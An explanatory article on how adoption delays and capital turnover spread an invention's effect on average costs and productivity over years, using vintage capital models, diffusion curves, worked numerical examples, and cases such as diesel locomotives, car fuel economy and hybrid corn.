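# How adoption and capital-turnover lags spread one invention's effect over years

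## How one invention becomes a gradual change in an average

Adoption and capital-turnover lags are the delays between when a new technique first works, or first goes on sale, and when most of the people and firms that could use it are using it. Economists study them because a technique can exist for decades before it does much for a country's productivity. An invention here is a discrete event with a date, but its effect on the average cost of making something, or on average output per hour of work, usually arrives over years. Hall and Khan (2003) open their survey of the research, *Adoption of New Technology*, by contrasting invention, which often looks like a single jump, with diffusion, the spread of the invention among its users, which looks continuous and rather slow.

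Inventions are also hard to foresee, which makes the regularity of many cost records surprising. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) made forecasts from past dates for 53 technologies, predicting later unit costs from earlier ones alone. Costs tended to fall by a roughly constant percentage each year, but that percentage differed greatly between technologies. A watt of solar capacity cost $256 in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013, a fall by a factor of about 2,330 after inflation. Since 1980, the price of solar modules has dropped by about 10% a year on average. Coal cost about the same in 2013 as in 1890. Some trends broke, but not sharply or often enough to ruin the forecasts.

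Gradual does not mean free of noise. Farmer and Lafond write the logarithm of cost in year *t* as

*y*ₜ = *y*ₜ₋₁ + *μ* + *n*ₜ,

where *μ* is the steady yearly trend and *n*ₜ is that year's shock. Each shock stays in the series for good, so forecasts get worse the further ahead they reach. The equation describes the regularity and leaves its cause open. Slow adoption is one candidate.

### Best practice and the stock average

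Best practice is the cost or productivity of the newest technique available at a given date. The stock average is the mean cost or productivity of the installed stock, which is all the equipment, old and new, in use at that date. An invention affects the two differently, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose ten factories each make the same number of chairs, at a cost of $10 a chair. At the start of year 1, a machine goes on sale that cuts the cost to $6. One factory installs it that year, two more in year 2, three in year 3, two in year 4, and one each in years 5 and 6.

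| Year | New installations | Factories with the machine | Best practice | Stock average | Share of the total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | $10 | $10.00 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | $6 | $9.60 | 10% |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | $6 | $8.80 | 20% |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | $6 | $7.60 | 30% |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | $6 | $6.80 | 20% |
| 5 | 1 | 9 | $6 | $6.40 | 10% |
| 6 | 1 | 10 | $6 | $6.00 | 10% |

Best practice drops by $4 in one step and then does not change again. The stock average takes six years to fall by the same $4, and it falls by at most $1.20 in any one year. It would be hard to tell from the stock average alone when the machine went on sale.

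The last column shows the lag weights, the fractions of an invention's total effect that arrive in each year after the invention. The share of the ten factories that have the machine, plotted over time, is the diffusion curve. Here it has the common S shape, rising slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. A factory's adoption lag is the time between the machine going on sale and that factory using it, which ranges from almost nothing for the first factory to about five years for the last.

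In real industries, factories differ in size, so a proper average weights them by output. The next invention also usually arrives before the last factory has adopted this one, in which case the stock average stays behind best practice indefinitely. Greenwood and Jovanovic (2001), in *Accounting for Growth*, put the productivity of a best-practice plant at two, three or more times that of the average plant, depending on the industry. Some of this gap presumably comes from good managers and good locations rather than slow adoption.

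Measures of best practice sometimes jump suddenly. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, searched 37 technological trends for events that abruptly added more progress than another century of the earlier trend would have, and found ten clear ones. All ten are records, such as the tallest structure, the longest bridge span or the warmest superconductor. Explosives had gone from about half the strength of TNT to about twice its strength over roughly a thousand years, and the first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were around 4,500 times as strong as TNT. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the fastest passenger liner, but it carried only two men, so the average speed of everyone who crossed the ocean that year can hardly have changed.

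Penicillin is a useful comparison because it is about as discrete as medical inventions get, and deaths are a total over a whole population. AI Impacts, the research group that published Grace's search, found that US syphilis deaths never fell abruptly by more than ten years' worth of ordinary progress between 1916 and 2015, whether because of penicillin or anything else. This fits the distinction between best practice and the stock average, but it is weak evidence because Grace was looking for abrupt progress and did not set out to compare records with averages.

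### Four delays

Four things can delay a factory's use of the new machine: deciding whether to adopt it, waiting for old equipment to wear out, retooling, and making complementary investments.

A firm takes time to decide on a new machine even if it expects to adopt it eventually. Hall and Khan point out that the choice at any date is between adopting now and adopting later. The benefits arrive year by year over the machine's life, while much of the cost, above all the cost of learning to use it, is incurred at the start and cannot be recovered. A firm that is unsure of the benefits therefore has a reason to wait until they clearly exceed the costs. Greenwood and Jovanovic add that the firm may not know the machine exists, or may prefer to let a competitor make the first mistakes.

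Firms delay buying new equipment until the old wears out because they have already paid for the old. The old machine only has to cover its running costs, whereas a new one must also earn back its purchase price. The theory of replacement uses this comparison to derive a formula for the best time to scrap a machine. Economists call this process capital turnover, in which new equipment replaces old through wear, scrapping and the growth of the stock. It can be very slow. Carlsson (1975), in *Scale and Performance of Blast Furnaces in Five Countries*, noted that the Swedish steel industry built only two new blast furnaces between 1954 and 1972. Even if every firm wanted the new equipment in the same year, some would have to wait because its makers could not supply them all.

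Retooling means rebuilding a production line or workplace so it can use the new technique. Part of its cost is the output the firm loses while the line stands idle, and a firm with full order books may put the work off for that reason alone.

Complementary investment is the spending on training, data, layout and organisation that an invention needs before it yields a return. It is easy to underrate because little of it looks like technology. Greenwood and Jovanovic observe that society pays to invent something once but pays to implement it for every user, and they cite an estimate by Jovanovic that implementation costs in the United States outweigh research costs by about 20 to 1. They also cite Bahk and Gort's study of 2,000 firms, which found that learning raised a plant's productivity by 15% over its first fourteen years. On that evidence, a factory that has adopted an invention may still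 be well over a decade from its full benefit.

Some of the four delays can overlap, so the total lag can be shorter than their sum. A firm can study the new machine while the old one ages, and it can start training people before delivery. A blast furnace's lining needs periodic replacement, which takes about a month, and Carlsson notes that the steelworks can bring in new technology during the same stoppage. Other steps have a fixed order. A firm decides to buy a machine before rebuilding a line for it, and people gain experience on the machine only once it is running.

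Suppose a factory needs one year to decide on a new machine, has an old machine with five years of life left, and needs three months to retool and two years for training and reorganisation. If these happen one after another, they take eight and a quarter years. If the firm decides while the old machine is still running and completes half of the training and reorganisation before the new one arrives, the total falls to six and a quarter years. The old machine's remaining life accounts for five of those years, so a faster decision would not shorten the total unless it led the firm to scrap the old machine early.

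The delays are harder to separate across a whole economy. Greenwood and Jovanovic simulated an economy in which equipment suddenly begins to improve faster, as it might with the arrival of information technology. They assumed that half of the potential users would take about twenty-five years to adopt, and that a new plant would need about fifteen to reach its full potential. Output per worker stalled and took about thirty years to climb back above the path it would have followed without the new technology. When they removed the learning period in new plants, it recovered ten years sooner. The slowdown was much weaker when they removed only the slow adoption. They chose these speeds as plausible values, so the simulation shows only what lags of this length could do. They also concede that separating the two lags is artificial, since a high cost of learning is a reason to adopt late.

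### Embodied and disembodied improvement

Capital turnover matters only for embodied improvements, which a user can get only by buying new equipment. A refrigerator that runs on half the electricity does nothing for a household that keeps its old one. In the standard example, from the economist Robert Solow's *After "Technical Progress and the Aggregate Production Function"* (2001), no amount of clever jet-engine technology could affect productivity unless airlines bought jets.

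A disembodied improvement also raises the performance of equipment already in place, as a better recipe does for an old oven. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite the historian Paul David's study of the Lawrence No. 2 cotton mill in the United States, whose inventory records list no new equipment between 1836 and 1856. Output per hour still grew by 2.3% a year, or nearly 60% over the two decades. Solow suspected that a good deal of productivity growth comes from such sources, including the ideas of observant workers and management. Retrofitting falls somewhere between the two kinds of improvement. Where a firm can cheaply fit the new technique to old equipment, as Solow had heard was common in chemical engineering, the age of the equipment matters much less.

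For decades economists found hardly any trace of embodiment in national statistics. Solow's explanation is that embodiment works through the average age of equipment. If investment runs at a steady rate, that age barely changes, so the statistics look the same whether all progress needs new machines or none does. Interest in the idea revived when economists began to track the quality-adjusted price of new equipment, which fell by about 4% a year relative to the price of consumer goods over the postwar decades.

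The usual yardstick for an economy's technology is total factor productivity, or TFP: output relative to all measured inputs together. If a bakery turns out more loaves with the same ovens and the same hours of work, its TFP has risen. In the form that Greenwood and Jovanovic give,

growth of TFP = growth of output per worker − *α* × growth of capital per worker,

where *α* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Say that loaves per worker rise by 5%, the bakery has 6% more oven capacity per worker, and *α* is 0.3. TFP has then grown by 5 − 1.8 = 3.2%. That remainder covers the better recipe. It also covers any improvement in the ovens themselves if the statistician has merely counted ovens, so TFP on its own does not separate disembodied progress from embodied.

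Measurement is even harder with a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use, that keeps improving, and that leads to further inventions. Electricity, for example, lit homes and drove factory machines, and it made the refrigerator and the radio possible. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology spend heavily on reorganising themselves, but national accounts record little of that spending as investment. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2020) built a model in which this omission makes productivity growth look too low in the early years and too high later, when the firms benefit from their investment. The J-curve is the resulting dip in measured productivity and the larger rise that follows.

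Averages can also change smoothly if progress consists of many small, independent inventions, because their separate jumps average out even when everybody adopts each one at once. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, 2009) uses a simple model to show that many attempts to improve the parts of a technology can add up to the regular cost curves that industries often record. This explanation and slow adoption can both be true, and telling them apart is a statistical problem. *Diffusion of Technical Change and the Decomposition of Output* (Lippi and Reichlin, 1994) approaches it by building an S-shaped diffusion curve into the trend of US output.

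### When the invention is an AI model

An AI model is software on a server, and the company that runs it can replace an old version with a new one in a day. Most customers use it over the internet, so they have almost no delay from waiting for old equipment to wear out. The provider may still need more chips before it can serve a larger model to everyone. Customers also have less retooling to do, often just changing the model's name in a program and checking that the results still hold up. Some put off even that by staying on a pinned version, which they keep calling by name after newer ones appear.

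Customers still have to decide to adopt and make complementary investments, and how much this delays the effect depends on where they start. For a firm that has already built its work around one model, the next model is close to a disembodied improvement, because the existing software, training and routines stay in place and yield more. A firm that has built nothing gets nothing from the upgrade. It still has to decide to adopt, and then work out new processes, products and business models and train its people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say general-purpose technologies, among which they name AI, require these investments. Each customer has to reorganise its own work, even though the provider installs a new model only once for all of them.

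## Replacing the installed stock in theory

Waiting for old equipment to wear out is the easiest of the four delays to calculate, because it depends mainly on how long machines last and how fast the industry is growing. Robert Solow built the standard model of it in *Investment and Technical Progress* (1960). His better-known model of the 1950s had treated all progress as disembodied, a matter of organising the same machines better. Greenwood and Jovanovic quote his later complaint that this was "as if all technical progress were something like time-and-motion study". In the 1960 model, a machine always uses the technique of the year it was made. Economists call the machines made in one year a vintage, and models of this kind vintage capital models.

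### The replacement formula

Suppose an invention goes on sale at time 0, and from then on everyone who buys a machine buys the new type. Let *K* be the capacity of the installed stock at that moment, *d* the yearly rate at which machines wear out, and *g* the yearly rate at which the whole stock grows. After *t* years, the surviving old machines have a capacity of *K* exp(−*dt*), and the whole stock has a capacity of *K* exp(*gt*). Dividing one by the other gives the share that is still old, exp(−(*d* + *g*)*t*). The rest is new:

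share of the stock newer than the invention = 1 − exp(−(*d* + *g*)*t*).

Wear and growth enter the formula in the same way. An industry that loses 4% of its machines to wear and grows by 6% each year modernises as fast as one that loses 10% and does not grow. This has some historical support. Greenwood and Jovanovic cite the historian Paul David's finding that the American industries expanding fastest in the early 1900s, such as tobacco and fabricated metal, tended to be the first to adopt electricity.

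For example, if new machines cut the cost of a unit of output from 100 to 70 and *d* + *g* is 10% a year, the average cost after *t* years is 70 + 30 exp(−0.1*t*).

| Years since the invention | Share of the stock that is new | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100 |
| 1 | 10% | 97 |
| 5 | 39% | 88 |
| 10 | 63% | 81 |
| 20 | 86% | 74 |
| 30 | 95% | 71 |

Half of the saving arrives within seven years, but a seventh takes more than twenty. The average delay, weighted by the saving that arrives each year, is 1/(*d* + *g*), or ten years.

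Average cost falls fastest in the first year, by almost 3, and more slowly every year after that, so the curve is not S-shaped. Replacement at a constant rate smooths a jump in best practice into a bend in the average. If the average had been steady at 100 before the invention, a careful observer could still date the invention from that sudden bend.

Actual diffusion often starts much more slowly than the formula predicts. Greenwood and Jovanovic report that diesel locomotives, introduced in the United States in 1925, took only twelve years to go from 10% to 90% of the stock. In the formula, that speed implies a *d* + *g* of about 18% a year. At that rate from the start, diesels would have made up half of all locomotives before 1930, but they did not reach half until 1951 or 1952. Railways must have kept buying steam locomotives long after the first diesel ran, contrary to the assumption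 that every buyer chooses the new type from the first day. Most of the delay therefore came from the decision to adopt, and only the last part of the diffusion looks like capital turnover.

For equipment in general, Greenwood and Jovanovic use a depreciation rate of 12.4% a year, in line with the US national accounts. If the stock also grew by 3% a year, half of it would be newer than a given invention after four and a half years, and 90% after fifteen.

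Solow's model also offers a way to add up machines of different ages. In the version that Greenwood and Jovanovic use, the effective capital stock at time *t* is

*k*(*t*) = ∫ exp(−*ds*) *q*(*t* − *s*) *i*(*t* − *s*) d*s*,

where the sum runs over all ages *s* from zero upwards, *i* is what firms spent on equipment at that time, and *q* is how much useful equipment a unit of spending then bought. They put the growth of *q* at 4% a year. A dollar that a firm spent ten years ago has shrunk to 29 cents through wear, and it bought equipment only 67% as good as today's, so it counts for about 19 cents.

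With equipment measured this way, Greenwood and Jovanovic attribute 63% of postwar US output growth to better equipment and 35% to improvements that benefit all capital and labour alike, so capital turnover could have delayed roughly three-fifths of the growth. The split depends on treating the falling relative price of equipment as a measure of technical progress. They also find the basic model inadequate because it makes the productivity slowdown after 1973 look even worse than the older method did, so they add slow adoption and learning.

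### Scrapping machines that still work

The formula treats *d* as a fixed rate of physical wear, but owners also scrap machines that still work. In 1960, the economist W. E. G. Salter gave the classic account of when they do so, which Rashid (1991) restates in *Costs of Production and Labour Productivity*. An old machine is worth keeping as long as its running cost per unit is below the total cost per unit of a new machine, including the purchase price and a normal profit.

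An old machine has a running cost of 60 per unit. If a new machine has a total cost of 70 per unit, the owner keeps the old one, even if the new one's running cost is only 40, because replacing it would cost 10 more per unit. If the new machine's total cost is 55, the owner should scrap the old one at once, however many years of service it has left.

Competition leads owners who never make this comparison to the same decision. Competitors build new plants as long as the product's price exceeds the total cost of making it there, and the extra output pushes the price down to that cost. The old machine earns 10 per unit above its running cost when the price is 70, but loses 5 per unit when the price falls to 55.

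Large inventions therefore spread faster than small ones. Suppose the running costs of the old machines in an industry are spread evenly between 50 and 90. A new machine with a total cost of 80 immediately makes a quarter of the old ones unprofitable. One with a total cost of 70 does this to half of them, and one at 55 to seven-eighths. The rest stay in service until they wear out. In the worked example above, only wear removes old machines, so the example assumes that their running costs are all below 70. For a much larger invention, the delay depends less on the life of old machines than on how quickly manufacturers can build new ones, and the average can fall almost as abruptly as best practice.

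An invention can also drive out old machines years later, without any further invention, if wages rise. Suppose the old machine costs 60 to run, 40 for labour and 20 for materials, and the new machine costs 70 in total, 10 for labour, 20 for materials and 40 for the machine itself. Rashid calculates that between 1978 and 1987 Malaysian wages rose by a factor of 2.12, while the prices of domestic materials and imported inputs both rose by a factor of about 1.30. If the new machine's price had risen in line with imports, the old machine's running cost would have risen to about 111 and the new one's total cost to about 99, so the old machine would have become worth scrapping.

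Rashid also compared the average techniques recorded in Malaysia's input-output tables for 1978 and 1983, which list what each industry buys from every other. At the same prices, the 1983 techniques cost less overall, and in most industries they used less labour. Salter's account predicts this pattern, but the tables describe whole industries, so they cannot show whether the plants with the highest costs closed or all plants improved together.

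### Fixed lives and replacement echoes

Exponential decay has the odd implication that a machine is as likely to fail in its first year as in its twentieth. The opposite assumption is that every machine works perfectly for a fixed number of years and then stops. Economists call this one-hoss shay depreciation, after a carriage in a nineteenth-century poem that runs for a hundred years and then falls apart all at once.

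Suppose the stock is not growing, machines last exactly ten years, and their ages are evenly spread. Firms then replace a tenth of the stock each year, just as they would with exponential decay at 10%. But the average cost in the earlier example now falls in a straight line, to 85 after five years and 70 after ten, when the invention has reached every user. With exponential decay it was still 88 after five years and 81 after ten. Cost falls faster with fixed lives because every purchase in the first ten years replaces a machine of the old type, whereas under exponential decay some purchases replace machines that were already of the new type. The average delay is five years instead of ten, so an economist who knows only how many machines firms buy each year could be wrong about the lag by a factor of two.

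The straight line depends on the machines' ages being evenly spread. If many firms bought their machines in the same year, those machines wear out together and the firms buy again one machine life later, a pattern called a replacement echo. For example, an industry might have 100 machines, each lasting exactly ten years. Firms buy 64 in year 0, perhaps during a boom, and 4 in each of the next nine years. At the start of year 3, an invention cuts unit cost from 100 to 70.

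| End of year | New machines | Average cost | Fall during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 100.0 | none |
| 3 | 4 | 98.8 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 16 | 95.2 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 28 | 91.6 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 92 | 72.4 | 19.2 |
| 12 | 100 | 70.0 | 1.2 |

Nearly two-thirds of the invention's effect arrives in year 10 alone, seven years after the invention, so anyone who looked for the cause in that year would miss it. Capital turnover delays the jump but does not smooth it. A very large invention can also create its own echo, because by Salter's rule it leads many owners to scrap their machines at once, which leaves the industry with machines of the same age.

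How long echoes last depends on what drives investment. Boucekkine, Licandro and colleagues (2003), in *Vintage capital and the dynamics of the AK model*, studied an economy in which every machine lasts exactly *T* years. Its capital stock changes by

*k*′(*t*) = *i*(*t*) − *i*(*t* − *T*),

that is, by this year's purchases minus those of *T* years ago, which are now wearing out. They first assumed that people invest a constant fraction of output. Output depends on all the machines bought in the last *T* years, so investment becomes a kind of moving average of its own past, and bunches in it gradually flatten out. The authors proved that the waves die away in this version of the model. In their numerical example, a permanent change raises the economy's long-run growth rate from 2.82% to 2.96% a year. In the standard model with exponential decay and no vintages, growth would reach the new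 rate immediately. Here it starts below the new rate and approaches it in waves.

Boucekkine and colleagues credit Benhabib and Rustichini (1991) with first recognising that waves of investment in vintage models can persist instead of fading. In real industries, though, much of the flattening probably comes from machines lasting different lengths of time. If the 64 machines in the example lasted anywhere from eight to twelve years, in equal numbers, firms would replace about 13 of them in each of five years instead of all 64 in one. Strong echoes are therefore most likely where machines have similar lives and a shared event, such as a boom, a war or a change in the law, led firms to buy them at the same time.

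### Does embodiment affect long-run growth?

One might expect an economy that has to buy new machines to benefit from progress to grow more slowly than one that gets its progress free. Phelps (1962), in *The New View of Investment*, analysed the long run and the short run separately, and the long-run answer was no. Boucekkine, del Río and Licandro (1999), in *The importance of the embodied question revisited*, restate the result. Phelps assumed that embodied and disembodied improvement each proceed at a constant rate that nothing in the economy can alter. Long-run growth is then proportional to

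disembodied rate + *α* × embodied rate,

where *α* is again capital's share of income. If embodied progress slows and disembodied progress speeds up enough to leave this sum unchanged, long-run growth does not change either.

The replacement formula shows why. Suppose each new vintage is more productive than the last by a steady *m* a year. With exponential decay, the best machine is then more productive than the average one by a factor of

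1 + *m*/(*d* + *g*).

None of these rates changes over time, so the factor is constant and the average grows exactly as fast as best practice, though it reaches any given level later.

With *m* at 4% and *d* + *g* at 15.4%, the best machine is about 26% more productive than the average, far less than the two- or threefold gap that Greenwood and Jovanovic report between best-practice and average plants. For steady turnover to produce even a twofold gap, new plants would have to improve by more than 15% a year, so most of the reported gap must come from something else.

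Embodiment does affect the path to long-run growth. When a country starts to save and invest more, the extra investment adds machines. If progress is embodied, the investment also makes the stock younger, which gives output a second boost until the average age of the stock stops falling. Phelps found that embodied progress makes the economy settle on its long-run path sooner.

The economist Edward Denison concluded in 1964 that embodiment hardly mattered for American policy, because making the capital stock a year younger would add little to output. In Greenwood and Jovanovic's accounts, equipment earns about 17% of income and improves by 4% a year, so making it a year younger would give a one-time increase in output of about 0.7%. They reply that his calculation misses the point, because models with different sources of progress lead to different policies even if this number is small.

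Vintage models later went out of fashion. Licandro, in *Vintage Capital Growth Theory*, attributes their collapse in the late 1960s to this controversy and to their technical difficulty, and describes an "astonishing revival" in the 1990s. Some of the revived models contradict Phelps. Boucekkine, del Río and Licandro assume that progress comes from experience: the more an economy invests, the better it becomes at making things. Some of this learning improves all production, and the rest improves only the next generation of equipment. They hold the total amount of learning fixed and vary the division between the two. Their solution for long-run growth can be written as

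growth = *R* / (*σ* + *λ*/(1 − *λ*)),

where *R* is the private return on investment after allowing for wear and impatience, *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time, and *λ* is the strength of learning in the making of equipment. If *R* is 6% and *σ* is 2, growth is 3% a year when no progress is embodied. It is 2% when *λ* is 0.5.

Growth falls because embodied progress makes equipment obsolete. Investors know that next year's better machines will reduce the value of the ones they buy today, so they invest less. Because investment is the source of learning in this model, progress slows too. The paper suggests that this could explain the productivity slowdown of the 1970s. The relative price of US equipment fell by 3.3% a year before 1974 and by 4% a year afterwards, which the paper interprets as a shift towards embodied progress. The timing fits this explanation,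 but it also fits Greenwood and Jovanovic's, in which firms were still learning to use the new equipment.

The two results conflict because they rest on different assumptions about where inventions come from. If investment cannot change the pace of invention, Phelps is right that capital turnover only delays and spreads the effects of inventions. If investment generates the next inventions, slow turnover can reduce their number. Phelps's assumption is the natural one for studying the effect of a single invention that already exists.

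### The price of new units and the stock in use

A product can have two installed stocks: the units in use and the factories that make new ones. The price of a new solar panel depends on the factories, not on how many old panels are still on roofs. Slow replacement by households can delay a fall in the average cost of solar electricity, but it cannot explain why the price of new panels falls so regularly. If capital turnover helps explain that regularity, it must be the turnover of production lines.

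The price may fall sooner than the factories' average cost because, in Salter's account, competition pushes it towards the total cost of the newest plants. In the worked example, the price could fall to 70 as soon as firms had built enough new plants, perhaps within a year or two. The average cost, including what owners originally paid for the old plants, would still be above 90, and the owners of those plants would bear the difference as a loss. The price can stay high for much longer where a few firms control an industry or new plants take years to build.

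Cars show how new units and the stock in use can diverge. The table below gives U.S. figures in miles per gallon from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Average Fuel Efficiency of U.S. Light Duty Vehicles* (2012).

| Year | New cars | All cars in use | New light trucks | All light trucks in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | 24.3 | 16.0 | 18.5 | 12.2 |
| 1985 | 27.6 | 17.5 | 20.7 | 14.3 |
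| 1990 | 28.0 | 20.3 | 20.8 | 16.1 |
| 1995 | 28.6 | 21.1 | 20.5 | 17.3 |
| 2000 | 28.5 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 17.4 |
| 2006 | 30.1 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 17.8 |

Between 1985 and 2000, the fuel economy of new cars rose by 3%, while that of all cars in use rose by 25%. For light trucks, the rises were 3% and 22%. Drivers were still replacing inefficient vehicles from the 1970s with the kind sold since the mid-1980s. Looking only at cars in use, one could mistake this turnover for steady improvement in new cars during the 1990s.

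The gap between the two series is less reliable than their changes over time. The figures for new vehicles come from standard tests that assume 55% city driving and 45% highway driving. The figures for vehicles in use come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Fuel Economy of Light-Duty Vehicles* (2017), which estimates the miles people actually drove per gallon. Real driving usually uses more fuel than the tests, so the two series would differ even if every car were new. The table stops in 2006 because the categories changed in 2007.

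If the series for cars in use had nearly caught up by 2000, the replacement formula fits its path with a turnover of between 10% and 20% a year. This is only a rough check because the average is weighted by miles driven, so a new car driven every day counts for more than an old one that is rarely driven. The earlier rise in new-car fuel economy also did not come from a single invention, since vehicles became lighter and less powerful between 1975 and the early 1980s (US Environmental Protection Agency [EPA], 2026).

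The average fuel economy of new vehicles does not measure best practice either. EPA estimates that in real-world driving it rose from 13.1 miles per gallon in 1975 to 27.2 in model year 2024, or 25.6 without electric cars and plug-in hybrids. Fuel economy improved within each type of vehicle, but buyers' growing preference for sport utility vehicles offset part of that progress. Manufacturers also do not add a new technique to every model at once, and EPA says a redesign cycle lasts about five years.

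A fuel-saving engine therefore spreads through two stocks in turn, the models on sale and the vehicles in use. Suppose manufacturers add it to their models evenly over five years, and the vehicles in use turn over at 10% a year. After one year, only about 1% of vehicles in use have the engine, compared with 10% if every new vehicle had it from the start. The share is 21% after five years and 52% after ten. It rises slowly at first, then faster, then slowly again, so the average no longer has the sudden bend that replacement alone would have produced.

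## How fast innovations spread, and why adopters wait

Most real diffusion curves are S-shaped, unlike the curve the replacement formula produces. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, showed this S shape in American farmers' use of hybrid corn seed, combines, corn pickers, balers and forage harvesters. Economists explain the shape in two main ways. In the contagion account, people adopt late because they hear about the invention late or take time to trust it. In the threshold account, people know about the invention from the start but wait until adopting it is profitable.

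### Learning from earlier users

Edwin Mansfield, an economist who studied how new equipment spread through American industry, proposed the contagion account in 1961. David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, sets out the reasoning. Firms meet at random, and those that already use the invention tell the others about it. If *P* is the share of firms that have adopted, the chance that a meeting brings together a user and a non-user is proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). The share of users then grows at the rate

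d*P*/d*t* = *bP*(1 − *P*),

where *b* is larger the more readily firms adopt once they have heard the news. Adoption is slow at first because there are few users to learn from, and slow at the end because there are few firms left to tell. The solution is the logistic curve,

*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*b*(*t* − *m*))),

where *m* is the date by which half the firms have adopted.

Suppose 1% of the firms in an industry use a new machine in year 0, and *b* is 0.5 a year.

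| Year | Share of firms using the machine | Rise over the previous four years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | none |
| 4 | 6.9% | 5.9 points |
| 8 | 35.5% | 28.6 points |
| 12 | 80.3% | 44.8 points |
| 16 | 96.8% | 16.5 points |
| 20 | 99.6% | 2.8 points |

A common measure of speed is the time a technique takes to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual users. On a logistic curve this is about 4.4/*b*, or nearly nine years here.

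David objects that the contagion account leaves out the economics of information. Firms can search for news of a better machine, and its makers can advertise, so neither has to wait for a chance meeting.

### Waiting until it pays

David developed the threshold account while studying the mechanical reaper, a horse-drawn machine that harvested grain with fewer workers. A reaper cost a small farm as much as a large one, so it paid only above a certain acreage. The American Midwestern farmers with the most wheat bought it first. The rest followed as the machine became cheaper relative to harvest labour, and after its inventor, Cyrus McCormick, substantially improved his 1834 design.

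For example, in a group of 100 farms, two have more than 160 acres, 14 have between 80 and 160, 34 have between 40 and 80, 34 have between 20 and 40, 14 have between 10 and 20, and two have fewer than 10. Their sizes form a bell curve when counted in doublings. A machine saves $1 of labour per acre. It costs $160 a year to own at first, and that cost halves every four years.

| Year | Yearly cost of the machine | Smallest farm on which it pays | Share of farms using it |
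|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $160 | 160 acres | 2% |
| 4 | $80 | 80 acres | 16% |
| 8 | $40 | 40 acres | 50% |
| 12 | $20 | 20 acres | 84% |
| 16 | $10 | 10 acres | 98% |

The adoption curve is S-shaped even though every farmer in this model is fully informed and buys at the right time. The break-even farm size falls at a steady rate, but farm sizes follow a bell curve, so adoption starts slowly among the few largest farms, speeds up among the many mid-sized ones and slows again among the few smallest.

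David shows that one particular bell curve, the log-logistic, produces exactly the logistic equation. If *λ* is the rate at which the break-even size falls, and *γ* is larger the more alike the firms are, then

*b* = *γλ*.

In David's simulations, *λ* is 0.3 a year and *γ* is 0.3, 0.45 or 0.6. With these values, the technique takes about 49, 33 and 24 years, respectively, to go from 10% to 90% adoption, although its cost falls equally fast in all three cases. If all firms were identical, they would all want the machine on the same date, and only its makers' capacity would slow its spread.

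A new technique's share of output can follow a logistic curve even if no firm ever switches to it. Suppose lower costs let firms that use the technique expand by 15% a year, while other firms expand by 5%. The ratio of new-technique output to old then grows by about 9.5% a year, so the new technique's share takes about 48 years to rise from 10% to 90% along a logistic curve.

The shape of a diffusion curve therefore does not show why adopters wait, although the reason matters for policy. A demonstration farm speeds up contagion, but it does not help a farmer who has correctly worked out that the machine is not yet profitable, whereas a subsidy would. Nelson (2004), in *Why and how innovations get adopted*, suggests that different models suit different innovations, depending on how strong the evidence is that they work and whether their benefits grow as more people use them.

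The two accounts also differ on how far an innovation spreads. In the simple contagion model, every firm adopts eventually. In the farm example, if the machine's cost stopped falling at $40, half the farms would never buy one. David adds that diffusion may not start if makers can cut their costs only through experience and nobody will pay the initial price.

### Waiting for a better version

A firm may wait even when the machine already pays, because next year's will be cheaper or better. In a model that David developed with the economist Trond Olsen, a firm that can buy a machine at any time should do so once

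yearly benefit ≥ interest on the price + expected fall in the price over the year.

Suppose a machine costs $10,000, never wears out, and saves a firm $1,500 a year. At 5% interest, those savings are worth $30,000, three times the price. The firm should still wait if the price is falling by 15% a year, because waiting a year saves $1,500 on the price and $500 in interest, and loses only $1,500 in benefits. After two years the price is $7,225 and waiting another year would save only about $1,445, so the firm buys.

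If the price were constant, any firm that saved more than $500 a year would buy at once. Because firms expect the price to fall, only those that save more than $2,000 a year buy at once. A technology that is improving quickly can therefore spread more slowly at first than one that has stopped improving.

Improvements to an innovation often depend on people buying it. Hall (2003) notes that what people learn while an innovation spreads makes it better. If too many buyers wait for a better version, the makers gain less experience and that version comes later.

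Buyers can also wait for their neighbours to learn. Stokey (2020), in *Technology Diffusion*, combines this kind of contagion with differences in farm size. In her model, farms pay a one-time cost to learn to use an invention, and that cost falls as more farms in the area adopt. Suppose the cost is $1,000 this year and will be $900 next year. At 5% interest, waiting saves 1,000 − 900/1.05, or about $143. If the invention adds $2 of profit an acre each year, only farms larger than about 71 acres should adopt now. Their experience then lowers the cost for smaller farms.

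### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, the classic test case, is bred by crossing unlike strains to get a plant that yields more than either. American companies began selling the seed on a large scale in the early 1930s. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the share of corn acreage planted with hybrid seed in each state and in smaller crop-reporting districts. He described each curve by its starting date, slope and ceiling. Stokey reports that he used 132 districts in 31 states, and that the curves accounted for more than 90% of the variation in every district.

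Griliches dated the start of each curve to the year in which hybrids reached 10% of the acreage. This was 1936 in parts of Iowa and after 1948 in parts of Alabama and Georgia. Much of this gap came from delays in supplying suitable seed, not from farmers' hesitation. Part of the delay was time spent on further invention, because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each area's climate and pests. Good hybrids for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Seed companies also first entered areas where corn took up a large share of the farmland, since they could sell more seed there.

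Once seed was available, the slope measured how quickly farmers took it up. A slope of 1.0 means hybrids went from 12% to 88% of the acreage in four years, and a slope of 0.5 means they took eight. Slopes were steepest in and around Iowa, where farmers had the most to gain. Hybrids raised yields by 15 to 20% almost everywhere, so an acre that had yielded 50 bushels gained 7.5 to 10, while an acre that had yielded 20 gained only 3 to 4. Farms with more acres of corn also gained more from the switch.

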